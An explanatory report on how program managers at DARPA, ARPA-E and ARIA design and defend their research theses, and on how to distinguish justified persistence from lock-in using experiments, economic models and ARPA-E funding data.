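# Fixed-term program managers and commitment to their own thesis

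## How a program built on one manager's thesis works

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, which founded it as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA pays outside researchers and does no research of its own. About 100 program managers run its portfolio. They come from universities, companies and other parts of government, and stay a few years. Two younger agencies follow the same pattern. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, received its first money in 2009. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had approved 15 programmes by March 2026 and supports more than 200 research teams, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). ARPA-E uses the title program director and ARIA uses Programme Director, but the job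 is much the same, so this report calls them all managers.

These agencies leave an unusual amount to the program manager. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) defines the model by its organisational flexibility and by managers' authority to design programs, select projects and manage them closely. It quotes the defence analyst Richard Van Atta, who told Congress in 2007 that the DARPA manager is the champion who "conceives and owns the program".

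The manager conceives a thesis, which is a stated claim about what researchers could achieve, by which route, and why it is worth funding now. Kathleen Fisher (2021), who was a DARPA manager from 2011 to 2014 and now heads ARIA, describes hers in *Serving as a DARPA PM*. Fisher thought formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software does what its designers specified, could produce practical software that is hard to hack. The conventional wisdom was that they worked only on toy problems. DARPA put $80 million into the idea over four and a half years, in a program called HACMS. In 2017, a team of professional attackers who started with full control of one section of a helicopter's mission computer tried to disrupt the aircraft in flight and failed.

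### From interview to approval

Program managers often have their thesis before they are hired. In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott, a manager at DARPA from 2017 to 2023, says the biggest part of the job interview is a practice pitch for a program. At ARPA-E, new programs come almost solely from ideas that candidates pitched in their interviews, according to the National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E*.

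The idea that gets a manager hired may not be the one that gets funded. Elliott estimates that nine times out of ten a DARPA manager ends up with a modified version of the pitch or with something else entirely. Elliott pitched a platform for AI in scientific modelling, but first launched a program on AI that can understand and coach a small human team, and sold the original idea later. In *Program Management at DARPA*, Jackel recalls arriving with only a general charter to apply machine learning to robotics. Jackel took over two programs that were winding down, spent six months watching field tests and asking questions, and then proposed three new ones. In *Become an ARIA Programme Director*, Fisher tells applicants that they do not need a fully formed plan. Some managers therefore bring their thesis with them, while others work it out in their first months with help from office directors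 and colleagues.

Managers refine the idea by talking to many people. At DARPA, they often organise this around a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s. The manager has to state the goal without jargon, explain what is new in the approach and why it should succeed, and estimate the cost. The last question is what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success, so the person making the claim also drafts the test of it.

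ARPA-E managers begin with what the agency calls a deep dive, in which they read the literature, visit laboratories and companies, and hold workshops. They are looking for "white space" that neither private firms nor other federal programs are likely to fill. One of the first managers spent six months canvassing people who work on power grids. Managers also try out draft ideas on colleagues elsewhere in the Department of Energy, and one manager told the National Academies' reviewers that blank stares or "that will never work" are signs of being on the right track. Treating doubt as a good sign makes sense as a way of finding neglected ideas, but it may also teach managers to discount expert doubt before the program begins. According to Azoulay and colleagues, designing a program can take up to 18 months of a manager's 36-month contract.

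ARIA does more of this in public. A manager first marks out an "opportunity space", an area that looks likely to yield breakthroughs, and collects comments from researchers. The manager then publishes a thesis with the programme's objectives and approach, according to ARIA's page about programmes. One such programme, Safeguarded AI, funds work on mathematical assurance for AI systems.

The manager's superiors then have to approve the program. Fisher describes a half-hour pitch to DARPA's Tech Council, made up of the agency's leadership and the heads of its offices, followed by a half-hour of questions. The manager is told either to go ahead or to rework the proposal. In Jackel's time, the office directors coached managers through this stage and the agency's director, Tony Tether, made the decision. At ARPA-E, all the other managers first get to attack the proposal in a session the agency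 calls "constructive confrontation". The proposal's author then revises it and takes it to the director, whose approval is required by the U.S. Code's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—Energy* (2017). ARIA's leadership team approves programmes with advice from a panel of arm's-length experts. Ministers have no say in the portfolio under the *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which ARIA signed with its sponsoring department, DSIT.

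### Choosing the performers

An approved program has a budget but no researchers, so the manager writes a call for proposals, which Fisher likens to a grant proposal one level up. The call sets out the goals, what the manager wants each team to do, and how the teams should work together. DARPA calls the teams that win funding "performers", and ARIA calls them "Creators".

The call usually divides the program into technical areas, each with its own goal, budget and performers. Elliott's program on human teams, ASIST, had three. One group of performers built AI agents and another studied the psychology and social science of teams. For the third area, the manager also chose the performer, a single team that built the virtual test bed, designed the experiments and ran the evaluations.

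ARPA-E's calls tend to express the manager's thesis as numerical targets. One category in a 2014 call for solar arrays was for systems that capture more than 30% of incoming solar energy and cost less than $125 per square metre to produce. A team that thinks the whole approach is mistaken has little to apply for, so the applicant pool probably leans towards the thesis before the manager reviews any proposals.

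At DARPA, the manager leads a small panel of government employees that reads the proposals. Jackel had perhaps a hundred to read. The panel ranked them, and the agency's director funded them in order of rank until the money ran out. Elliott took the chosen proposals to a meeting with the office's leadership, which approved them.

ARPA-E asks outside experts for scores and comments, but the scores are not binding. A merit review board, usually chaired by the manager who proposed the program, weighs them. The statute gives the manager the task of selecting projects, but in practice the manager recommends projects and the agency's director makes the final selection. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, two of Azoulay's co-authors, calculated where the cutoff in each program would have been if ARPA-E had simply ranked projects by average score. About half of the projects ARPA-E funded from 2009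 to 2015 scored below their program's cutoff.

ARIA (2024) set itself more formal rules. At least three other experts, two of them from outside the agency, read each full proposal alongside the manager, but none of them can advance or reject an applicant. The manager then presents a preferred portfolio at a meeting held to test it, and can change it in response. The chief executive approves which applicants the agency encourages to write a full proposal and, later, the final selection. Managers must step aside if they have a conflict of interest with an applicant. Attachment to the thesis does not count as a conflict, and it would be hard to treat it as one because ARIA asks managers to pick projects that serve the programme's objectives.

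### Running the program

Each performer works towards milestones, which are agreed results with dates. DARPA's *Program Managers* lists defining milestones as one of the manager's tasks. ARPA-E staff start from the result they hope for and work backwards to a series of pass-or-fail points, the first typically early in the second year. Performers tend to propose milestones they expect to meet, and the agency pushes for harder ones. The two sides can renegotiate a milestone later if there is "still a clear path to the final objective". Whether such a path exists is largely a matter of judgement, and the manager who wrote the objective is the person most closely involved.

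Program managers are in frequent contact with the researchers they fund. Elliott describes meetings every six months with as many as 200 people, working-group calls most days, and site visits that take a full day for each performer. ARPA-E managers receive quarterly reports, visit sites and bring all the performers in a program together once a year. ARIA's managers rely on one-to-one calls, site visits and programme-wide meetings. This contact gives a manager far more information about the research than an ordinary funder has, but the information may not be candid. Jackel warns that a new manager suddenly acquires many friends, and that "people never contradict you", because they depend on the manager for money.

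Superiors check on programs much less often. Elliott briefed the leaders of the office or the agency once a year. Jackel reported on each program about once a year and otherwise had nearly full autonomy. At DARPA, then, once leadership has approved a program and the choice of performers, the manager makes most of the later decisions, such as where to add resources, which teams to bring together, and which approaches to drop.

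The agencies differ most in how they stop projects. By law, an ARPA-E manager can only recommend ending a project, and the director has the power to terminate a whole program. The agency can also redirect a project or put it on hold. By May 2015 it had terminated 21 projects early for missing their milestones. ARIA says its managers can shut down or redirect "dead-end efforts", and does not mention needing anyone else's approval.

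### How this differs from an ordinary grant

In a typical research grant, such as one from the US National Science Foundation, the applicant proposes the idea. Other academics review the proposal, and the funder combines their opinions, often by ranking proposals by average score. The winner then runs the project with little interference. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute goes further by funding scientists without tying them to a project, so they can change direction when they like. Azoulay and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which these scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose federal health grants fixed their aims in advance.

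Azoulay and colleagues argue that that finding doesn't count against close management, because an ARPA-style agency moves the exploring from the researcher to the manager, who does it by choosing the goals and the mix of projects. This changes who has a stake in a bad result. An ordinary grant tests the researcher's idea, and if the results undermine it, the funder has hundreds of other grants and no particular attachment to this one. In a DARPA program the idea is the manager's, and the manager has a large say in whether the performer who reports the bad result carries on. Fisher noticed the difference as early as the selection stage, when reading proposals for her own program felt nothing like reviewing for the National Science Foundation, because the program's success depended on them.

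### How long managers stay

DARPA states that its managers typically serve less than five years. The U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering* limits those who join through DARPA's special hiring authority to four years, which the director can extend by up to two. Others come on loan from a university, as Fisher did, and she gives six years as the maximum for everyone. ARPA-E's statute allows terms of up to three years, which the agency can renew. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress amended that section in 2018 and 2020 without changing the clause on terms. ARIA's figures come from its *Term-limited by design* (2026), where it also argues that the limit forces managers to cut projects that are not working.

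| Agency | Term | Extension | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Typically under five years | Special hiring authority: four years, plus up to two | DARPA; U.S. Code |
| ARPA-E | Up to three years | Renewable | U.S. Code |
| ARIA | Typically three years | Possibly two more | ARIA |

Programs can easily outlast these terms. Fisher ran HACMS for only its first half. At ARPA-E, the projects in a program typically last three years, so a manager who spends 18 months on design and serves a single term will see at most half of the research based on their thesis before someone else takes over.

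A manager can therefore hold on to the program only until the term ends. But what happens to the manager's judgement before then, as results come in on their own thesis?

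## What counts as commitment and what counts as lock-in

Lock-in means keeping to a thesis despite evidence that would change the mind of an equally informed person who had not written it, or who did not share the manager's deadline. On most days, a locked-in manager acts much like one with a sound commitment. Both keep the work funded, defend it to their superiors and push performers through setbacks. Persistence alone is not a fault, and agencies want it because they would rarely learn anything from programs that stopped at the first bad result.

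### Comparing the author with a substitute

To tell commitment from lock-in, imagine a competent manager who did not write the thesis but has the same evidence, powers and months left as the author. If that manager would change course and the author doesn't, the author is staying because they wrote the thesis. If that manager would also stay, but a funder who expects to be around for many years would change course, the deadline is the reason. If the funder would stay too, the author is doing the job.

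"The same evidence" is a demanding condition, because a substitute who had only a team's quarterly reports would know less than an author who had also visited the laboratory. Powers matter too, because if an ARPA-E manager recommends stopping a project and the director refuses, the project continues, but the manager is not the one who is locked in.

Lock-in comes in degrees. Most authors would give up eventually, and the degree of lock-in is how much more bad news they need than the substitute does. An author who stops after the fourth failed test, when the substitute would have stopped after the second, has used two extra tests' worth of the agency's time and money. The delay counts as lock-in whether the author misread the results or read them correctly and dreaded admitting a mistake, which the substitute would not have to do.

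### Other reasons for staying

Some good ideas take a long time to work, and the substitute would keep funding them too. Improving results help distinguish commitment from lock-in, as does a manager's ability to name a cause of failure that the next experiment could remove. The distinction is harder to see in hindsight. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) presents a model of project funding in which spending runs past the point where benefits equal costs, even though nobody makes a decision error. Labels also obscure the distinction. Johannes Müller-Trede of IESE Business School points out that business students learn to condemn people who honour sunk costs and to admire people who persevere, though these may be the same people.

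Ambiguous results can also keep a project going. *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment* reports an experiment in which people repeatedly allocated money to market a software product. Those who got ambiguous feedback early on put in more money when the results later turned bad, while those who got clear feedback did not. The effect was weaker when people had a standard to judge the results by. Milestones should help for the same reason, as long as a missed one is evidence about the idea as well as the team.

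Contracts usually leave a manager some choice, though the manager may claim they don't. Under ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), the agency reviews each grant every quarter and can then raise or lower the funding, redefine what the team must produce, or end the agreement. Either side can also end it at any time with 60 days' notice. ARIA then owes the costs that the team can't avoid, but its total payments can't exceed the maximum it originally agreed to.

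American contracts can also be ended early, although the manager does not control the decision. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets the standard terms for US government contracts. Under FAR's *52.249-6 Termination (Cost-Reimbursement)* (2004), a contracting officer can stop the work after deciding that this is in the government's interest. The government then pays the costs so far, the cost of settling with subcontractors and part of the fee. Changing course therefore takes time and money. If stopping a team costs nearly as much as letting it finish, the substitute would let it finish. But a 60-day notice period can't explain why a manager keeps a team for another year.

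Prior belief is the hardest of these reasons to separate from authorship, because the agencies hire people for their ideas. Suppose a manager starts out 80% sure that an approach works, and a sceptic starts out 40% sure. A team then misses two milestones, and each miss is twice as likely if the approach is a dead end than if it works. If both people update correctly, the manager falls to 50% and the sceptic to about 14%. If the approach is worth funding only when it has at least a one-in-three chance of working, the manager carries on and the sceptic would stop, though both have reasoned correctly. A fair substitute for the manager must therefore start out equally confident. If the manager is still 75% sure after the second miss and the substitute is at 50%, prior belief doesn't explain the difference.

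*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) describes an experiment that tried to separate commitment from lock-in, using 142 business students and mid-level managers. Some participants decided whether to launch a new valve for trucks and, if they launched it, took charge of it, with a fast track to senior management if it succeeded. Others gave anonymous opinions while a fictional boss made the decision. Everyone who continued to the second stage then saw figures showing that the company would do better to drop the valve and sell the equipment. Of the 130 people in the final analysis, 52% chose to carry on. People who had liked the product at the start but had not made the decision also stuck with it, and the researchers found no significant difference in how the two groups revised their beliefs.

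So people can persist with a failing idea that they did not choose. But those who had made the launch decision were still more likely to continue. The estimated effect hardly shrank when the researchers controlled for how promising each person now thought the product was, though it became too imprecise to be statistically significant. If belief in the idea is the problem, an agency won't fix it by replacing the manager who came up with the idea with another who believes in it.

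### Aim, route and project

A manager can stay committed to a thesis at three levels. The aim is the result the manager wants, the route is the technical approach the manager is betting on, and a project is one team's attempt to follow that route. In Fisher's HACMS program, the aim was practical software that is hard to hack, the route was formal methods, and individual teams had their own projects.

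Different evidence casts doubt on the project, the route and the aim. The project is in doubt if one team fails while others succeed with the same approach. The route is in doubt if several independent teams run into the same obstacle. The aim is in doubt if nobody needs the result any more, or if no route could plausibly reach it.

A manager can drop projects without questioning the approach they share. If all eight teams in a program use the same approach, and the manager stops three of them and divides their money among the other five, that approach still receives the entire budget. A manager who is certain of the approach may even stop more projects than a doubter would, because a manager that certain will blame every failure on the team.

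Project records are limited evidence of whether a manager would give up a thesis. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses ARPA-E's internal data to show that staff often change projects, especially their timelines, and respond more to poor performance than to strong performance. This is good evidence that managers monitor their projects and act on the results. It doesn't show whether they would abandon an approach, since a manager who doubts the approach and one who blames the team might both shorten the same project. ARIA likewise encourages its teams to raise possible pivots early and says it celebrates a failed project as "a learning or pivot", but a manager could welcome many such pivots without changing the thesis.

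### Four invented managers

Imagine four managers, each running a three-year program to halve the cost of desalinated water with a new kind of membrane. Six teams are building versions of it.

Ward's best team missed its durability target in month 12 and again in month 15, and Ward kept funding it. The membrane had lasted 40 hours in the first tests, then 300, then 700, against a target of 1,000, and the failures came from the glue around the edge, not the membrane itself. The team reached the target in month 20, but Ward's persistence was justified by the evidence available in month 15, which would have persuaded a substitute to continue as well.

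One of Lund's teams reports that salt builds up inside its membrane and will probably do so in every version. Lund stops the project because the team missed a milestone, and gives the money to a team whose tests are too short for any salt to appear. Lund is locked in to the route, even though this willingness to drop projects looks like tough management. A substitute might also have stopped the team, but would have paid someone to check the salt result.

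Costa receives the same report and asks two other teams to repeat the test. They find salt too, so Costa moves most of the budget to a method that uses waste heat and no membrane. Costa has given up the route but kept the aim. Moving the money makes the change real, because Costa could have rewritten the thesis and left the membrane teams as they were. Costa might still be locked in to the aim. If new estimates showed that pumps and pipes alone cost more than half of today's price, no method could hit the target, and a substitute would want to lower the target or close the program.

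Reid gets the report with nine months left. Reid agrees that the membrane has no future, but reckons that a new call for proposals, the selection and the contracts would use up nearly all of the remaining time, so the teams carry on. A substitute with nine months might well do the same, whereas a funder who would still be there in three years would start the switch now. The deadline is therefore holding Reid back. If Reid had two more years and still stayed with the membrane, having written the thesis would become the likelier explanation.

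### What would reveal lock-in

A program's success or failure doesn't show whether its manager was committed or locked in. Suppose Ward's membrane had stayed stuck at 40 hours for no known reason, and Ward had kept paying for the work until a supplier happened to bring out a coating that solved the problem. The program would have succeeded, but Ward would still have been locked in. Managers also sometimes stop for good reasons, and a rival later gets the same approach to work. Similarly, the 2017 helicopter test in HACMS supported Fisher's confidence in formal methods, but it doesn't show what Fisher would have done if the early results had been bad.

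Seeing what happens when one condition changes is more useful. If a manager changes course soon after winning an extension, with no new results in between, the deadline was probably the obstacle. If the course changes only when a successor takes over, the first manager's authorship of the thesis is a more likely obstacle. In *Inheriting Losers*, Jin and Scherbina (2011) made this kind of comparison with mutual funds. New managers sold the inherited shares with the worst recent performance at higher rates than any other inherited shares, even after the researchers adjusted for what continuing managers were doing with the same shares at the time. The pattern was stronger when the new manager came from outside the firm. Continuing managers may have been unable to ignore past losses or may have been protecting their careers. Either would count as lock-in, since the new managers had neither problem.

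Successors often take over because things are going badly, which makes it hard to compare them fairly with incumbents. *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025) avoids this problem by studying Indian banks during the global financial crisis. Of 27 government-controlled banks, 11 changed chiefs because of an age-based retirement rule, while the others faced similar conditions under their existing chiefs. Fixed terms allow a similar comparison at research agencies, because many managers leave on a date unrelated to their program's results.

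A successor's change of course can still mislead, because the successor may know less than the predecessor did. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (2018) found that new chief executives at banks with age-based retirement set aside more money for bad loans and reduced lending. The paper's explanation is that newcomers know less about a bank's risks, so they may be cautious where a better-informed predecessor had reason not to be. Drexler and Schoar's *Do Relationships Matter* found that borrowers were less likely to get new loans while their loan officer was on leave, and that the effect was smaller when the bank expected the absence. A research manager's departure is usually expected, so a manager who has a reason to pass on what the reports leave out has time to do it.

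An agency can test for lock-in without waiting for a handover. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested senior executives on a similar product decision, and many stayed with the failing product. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that when the researchers gave the financial figures to 20 academic experts, all 20 chose to stop. An agency could likewise give reviewers a program's file, cut off at the date of the decision so that they don't know the outcome. Comparing the manager's decision with those of reviewers who had been equally hopeful about the field would show whether writing the thesis made the difference. Including sceptical reviewers would show how much depended on prior belief. Each reviewer could decide twice, once with the manager's remaining months and once with several years, to show the effect of the deadline. The file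 would lack whatever the manager learned on calls and site visits, so the exercise would work best where managers had written down their reasons at the time.

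## Why a funder may want a manager who keeps to a thesis

Teams in a research program often have to build things that are useful only if the program keeps the same direction. In Elliott's ASIST program at DARPA, for example, the AI builders and the psychologists all relied on one virtual test bed. If they had expected Elliott to switch test beds after a year, they would have had good reason to keep their work general, publish what they could and put off combining it with other teams' work. A program in which every team hedges like this can fail even if its thesis is right. Azoulay and colleagues quote a DARPA manager who compares the job to that of an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument but has to understand all of them.

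A manager who reacts to every new result can therefore leave everyone worse off, including performers who would gladly have committed if they had known that the others would too. Some economists go further and argue that, because people can foresee that a reasonable manager will change course when new evidence arrives, it may be better to appoint someone who is a little too reluctant to do so. That would count as lock-in, since an unbiased substitute would change course sooner, but the funder would have deliberately chosen a small amount of it. The formal versions of the argument are about companies and apply only partly to research programs.

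### Making an idea worth working on

In the model in Rotemberg and Saloner's *Visionaries, Managers, and Strategic Direction* (2000), a company can reward an employee for an idea only if it carries out a project that uses it. A chief executive with "vision" is biased towards certain projects. This bias changes which projects go ahead, and therefore which ideas are worth an employee's effort.

Suppose that developing an idea is worth an employee's time and trouble only if the expected reward is more than 6. The reward is 10 if the company adopts the idea, and an unbiased chief executive would adopt it half the time, so the employee expects 5 and doesn't bother. Now suppose everyone knows that the chief executive leans towards batteries, which raises the chance of adoption to 70% for a battery idea and lowers it to 30% for a fuel-cell idea. The battery employee expects 7 and gets to work. The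 fuel-cell employee expects 3 and does nothing, as would have happened under the unbiased chief executive. If any expected reward above 4 were enough, however, both employees would develop their ideas under an unbiased chief executive, and the company would lose the fuel-cell idea because of the bias. The company also loses out whenever the chief executive picks a favoured project over a better one.

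Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2008), in *Economists' Perspectives on Leadership*, describe how a leader who says early on what the company won't pursue saves people from chasing too many leads. A published program thesis does this too, since researchers can see which approaches the manager wants before they spend weeks on a proposal.

The rest of the model fits a research program less well. Performers get paid for doing the research, whether or not anyone adopts the result, so the manager's vision matters to them mainly when they decide whether to apply and when they hope for another phase. Rotemberg and Saloner also find that a company may earn more if objective managers decide which projects to investigate, even though those managers will sometimes depart from the chief executive's strategy. DARPA and its imitators usually have one person set the strategy and choose the projects.

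### Attracting people who agree

A manager with strong beliefs also attracts employees with similar beliefs in the labour market that Van den Steen (2005) models in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*. Their agreement gives the firm a direction, which can make it optimal to hire such a manager. When success depends on making the right decisions, people want colleagues who will make them, and they expect this of people who share their views. Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* gives this as one reason why members of an organisation so often think alike.

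Sorting is probably stronger in a research program than in a firm, because the manager chooses from applicants who already favor the thesis. The resulting teams need little persuading and will work hard on an approach that most of their field has given up on. But while a firm mostly wants its plan to succeed, a research agency is also paying to find out whether the thesis is true. A team of believers may be slow to run the experiment that could disprove it, and the manager may have turned away the people who would have thought of that experiment.

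Strong belief helps only with some decisions. Van den Steen (2016), in *Strategy and the Strategist*, finds that a strategist's vision can improve how well an organisation carries out a strategy, but only if the belief is about a strategic decision that the strategist controls. Strong belief about other matters, such as decisions that belong to subordinates (an example from an earlier draft by Van den Steen), may do harm. Kathleen Fisher's belief in formal methods was about the approach of the whole HACMS program, which was Fisher's to choose. If Fisher had held equally firm views on how each team should write its proofs, they could have hindered people who knew more about it.

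### How much stubbornness helps

Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2012), in *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture*, present a model for calculating how stubborn a leader should be. It has one leader and many followers, who all want the organisation to suit its circumstances but don't know exactly what those are. The leader announces a direction based on an early estimate. Each follower then receives some private information, guesses what the leader will finally decide, and acts on that guess. After that, the leader receives a second piece of evidence and makes the final decision. A "resolute" leader overrates the precision of the early estimate, and so changes direction less in response to the second piece of evidence.

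An unbiased leader in this model can't credibly promise to stick to an announcement. Before the followers act, the leader wants them to treat the announcement as final, but once they have acted, the leader would rather use the new evidence. The followers expect this, and because each has different private information, they guess differently about what the leader will do and act differently as a result. They would all gain from coordinating, but no follower takes this into account because each has a negligible effect on the group's coordination.

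Suppose a battery program has to settle on one operating temperature. The manager announces an early estimate of the best temperature. Each team then runs its own test and builds a part for the temperature it expects the manager to finally choose. The manager gets a later result and makes the final choice. The early estimate, each team's test and the later result all have an average squared error of 1. The program has three losses, all measured in squared distances: how far the final temperature is from the best one, how far the teams' parts are from the final temperature, and how far the parts are from their own average. Putting these values into the paper's formulas gives the following losses for four kinds of manager.

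| Manager | Wrong final temperature | Parts that don't suit it | Scatter among parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the early estimate no credence once the later result arrives | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 1.333 |
| Weighs both correctly | 0.592 | 0.122 | 0.020 | 0.735 |
| Overrates the early estimate by 12.5% | 0.609 | 0.107 | 0.018 | 0.733 |
| Never moves from the early estimate | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

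(Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The manager who chases the latest result gets closest to the best temperature, but the teams' parts don't suit the choice, so the total cost is 81% higher than under the unbiased manager. Under the manager who never moves, the parts fit perfectly but often at the wrong temperature, and the total cost is 36% higher. A slightly stubborn manager does best, but even the ideal amount of bias saves less than 0.2%, and a manager who overrates the early estimate by more than about 27% does worse than the unbiased one.

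The unbiased manager is already quite steady. The early estimate gets 71% of the weight in the final choice, even though it is no more reliable than the later result, because the teams have built parts close to it and a big change would waste them. So most of the steadiness that performers need can come from properly accounting for disruption, which any competent substitute would also do.

A more precise later result raises the saving, though never above 4% if the manager and the teams start out equally well informed. The saving grows more if scatter does much more harm. With ten times the harm assumed in the table, the ideal manager treats the early estimate as more than twice as precise as it is and saves about 9%. Even then, a manager who ignores the evidence and never moves does worse than an unbiased one. The model therefore supports some resolve in programs where everything has to fit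 together, and very little elsewhere.

The manager of a research program may not want its teams to take the same approach. A manager who funds three rival battery chemistries because nobody knows which will work wants the teams to differ, but the model treats differences between teams only as harmful. In the model, followers also care about the success of the whole organisation, whereas researchers in a university laboratory have their own papers, students and next grant to think about.

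### What the performers know

In the battery example, the later result comes from outside. Bolton and colleagues also consider a leader who can learn only by watching what the followers do, which is closer to a program manager's position. Here the leader's resolve can cut off the evidence. If followers expect the leader to ignore them, they copy the announced direction, so the leader learns nothing from watching them and has no reason to change. Bolton and colleagues call this the dictatorial equilibrium, and it persists because everyone's expectations turn out to be correct. Jackel describes something similar in warning that people never contradict a DARPA manager.

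The model also has an equilibrium in which followers act on what they know and the leader learns from their combined output. It exists only if that output is clear enough, and a more resolute leader needs clearer output. If the manager and the teams start out equally well informed, the variance of the noise in the output must be no more than 1/48 of the variance of the manager's early estimate. If the manager believes the estimate is twice as precise as it is, the limit is 1/96. Above a certain level of noise, a leader who underrates the early estimate does better than an unbiased one, because followers then rely more on their own information. Research results are usually noisy, and teams usually know more than the manager about their own experiments, which are both reasons to think a flexible manager suits a research program.

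The teams in a program can also talk, which the followers in the model can't. A manager can learn more by visiting laboratories and reading quarterly reports than by watching which direction the teams take. These methods work less well if teams think they will lose their funding for a frank report.

### Promises and oversight

Bolton and colleagues argue that a funder can't get steadiness by hiring an unbiased manager under a contract that penalises changes of direction. The followers know that once they have committed themselves, the organisation and the leader will both gain by cancelling the penalty and using the new evidence. Research agencies promise even less than such a contract would. ARIA's standard grant letter lets the agency redefine a team's work at a quarterly review, so performers have to judge how steady the work will be from what they know of the manager.

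Performers also have to believe that the manager's superiors won't step in. In their 2008 survey, Bolton and colleagues point out that staff may doubt a chief executive's plan if the board could block it later, and suggest that a weak board may be a prerequisite for successful leadership. They also draw on earlier work by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who showed that an owner who keeps the power to overrule a manager weakens the manager's incentive to become well informed. At DARPA, this is an argument for briefing the leadership only once a year, as Elliott did. But Bolton and colleagues also cite the newspaper executive Conrad Black, who went to prison for fraud and whom a more watchful board could probably have restrained. A research agency risks wasted money more than fraud, but it has the same trade-off. When superiors look at a program less often, its performers can rely more on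 the manager's word, but a mistaken thesis can also last longer.

Evidence from companies suggests that people do respond to a leader's conviction. Phua, Tham and Wei (2018), in *Are overconfident CEOs better leaders?*, classed chief executives as overconfident if they chose to stay heavily exposed to their own firms' risks. Suppliers to these firms invested more in assets specific to the relationship and stayed longer, and the firms' visible expansion did not fully explain this. Phua and colleagues also found that employees left less often and held more company stock in their benefit plans. The models predict this behaviour, but the suppliers and employees may have committed themselves to a bad plan. Program managers also have no shares to hold, so performers have less evidence of how firmly a manager believes in a thesis.

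### How ARPA-E's managers chose projects

A manager's conviction affects a program only if the manager acts on it when other experts disagree, as managers at ARPA-E did. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared managers' choices with outside reviewers' scores for 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015. They excluded open calls, in which several managers choose together. Each proposal had three reviews on average, and the agency selected 31% of the proposals. Staff told the researchers that the agency's director follows the manager's recommendation in the vast majority of cases.

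Goldstein and Kearney found that about half of the 165 funded projects they studied scored below their program's cutoff. These projects had finished by the end of 2015 and had received $393 million in total. Each program's cutoff depended on how many proposals it chose. The battery program BEEST, for example, chose 9 of 74, so its cutoff fell just below the ninth-highest score. Ranking proposals by their average score would have excluded 55% of the 165 projects, ranking by lowest score 52%, and ranking by highest score 47%. More than a quarter of the projects would have been excluded by all three methods.

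The managers took some account of quality as the reviewers saw it. If they had chosen regardless of the scores, about 69% of the funded projects would have fallen below the line. Each extra point of average score, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 19-percentage-point increase in the chance of selection. Under strict ranking by average score, the increase would have been about 47 percentage points.

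Managers tended to favour proposals that at least one reviewer liked a lot. Between two proposals with the same average score, they were more likely to pick the one that reviewers disagreed about. When Goldstein and Kearney analysed the highest and lowest scores together, the highest still predicted selection and the lowest did not. The result for disagreement was no longer statistically significant when they excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, but the preference for a high top score remained. This is a sensible way to choose among proposals that are each unlikely to succeed, because a proposal that nobody hates may also be one that nobody finds exciting.

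The managers also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others in the same program with the same average score. This finding is less certain because the word appeared in only 2% of reviews and was one of 15 the researchers tested.

### How the low-scoring projects did

The projects that would have lost if proposals had been funded by rank did about as well as the others on most short-term measures. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had produced a publication, a patent application or some sign of commercial progress, such as private funding or a new company, and whether it had produced at least one of these or all three. They compared the two groups on these five measures under three ways of ranking the proposals, and found no significant difference in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

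Both exceptions concern projects whose lowest score was below the line. These were 14 percentage points less likely to have led to a patent application and 11 points less likely to have produced any of the three outputs, although the second result was only weakly significant. The two results overlap, because a patent application is one of the three outputs, and 15 comparisons will often produce a result or two by chance. Still, both involve the harshest reviewer's score, which managers gave the least weight, and those reviewers may have noticed a real problem.

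The finding that projects with low average scores did "about as well" as those with high scores is also very uncertain. The low scorers lead by an estimated 3 percentage points in patent applications, but the margin of error allows for a gap of 20 points in either direction. The oldest projects had started only six years before the study period ended, and ARPA-E's aim of transforming the energy system would take decades to show results.

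The study lacks the most important comparison, between the low-scoring proposals that managers picked and the high-scoring ones that lost their place, because nobody knows what the rejected teams would have achieved with the money. Every project in the study had a manager's approval, including those with excellent scores. The similar results could mean that managers spotted merit that reviewers had missed, or that neither group can predict which projects will produce a patent within a few years. Goldstein and Kearney acknowledge that ARPA-E's projects may have done better than, worse than or as well as the ones another method would have chosen. Their study gives good evidence that managers can overrule reviewers without obvious harm to short-term results, but no direct evidence that doing so improves a program.

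### Whether programs narrow to the manager's taste

A manager with this much freedom could fill a program with variations on one favourite idea. Goldstein and Kearney interviewed nine current and former ARPA-E staff and found mixed evidence on this. Managers and agency leaders said they wanted a range of approaches, and BEEST funded new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that did not use lithium. The interviewees also said managers might compare proposals only with others of the same type. This could explain some of the low-scoring choices, because a manager can see when a proposal is the only one of its kind, while a reviewer who reads only a handful can't.

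But the managers interviewed also differed in their approach. Some mixed safe and risky projects, while others preferred high risk throughout. Several said they ignored the scores and read the written comments. A manager might also discount reviewers who were working outside their expertise or tended to mark low. Each of these can be good judgement, but each also gives a manager a respectable reason to set aside criticism of a proposal they already like.

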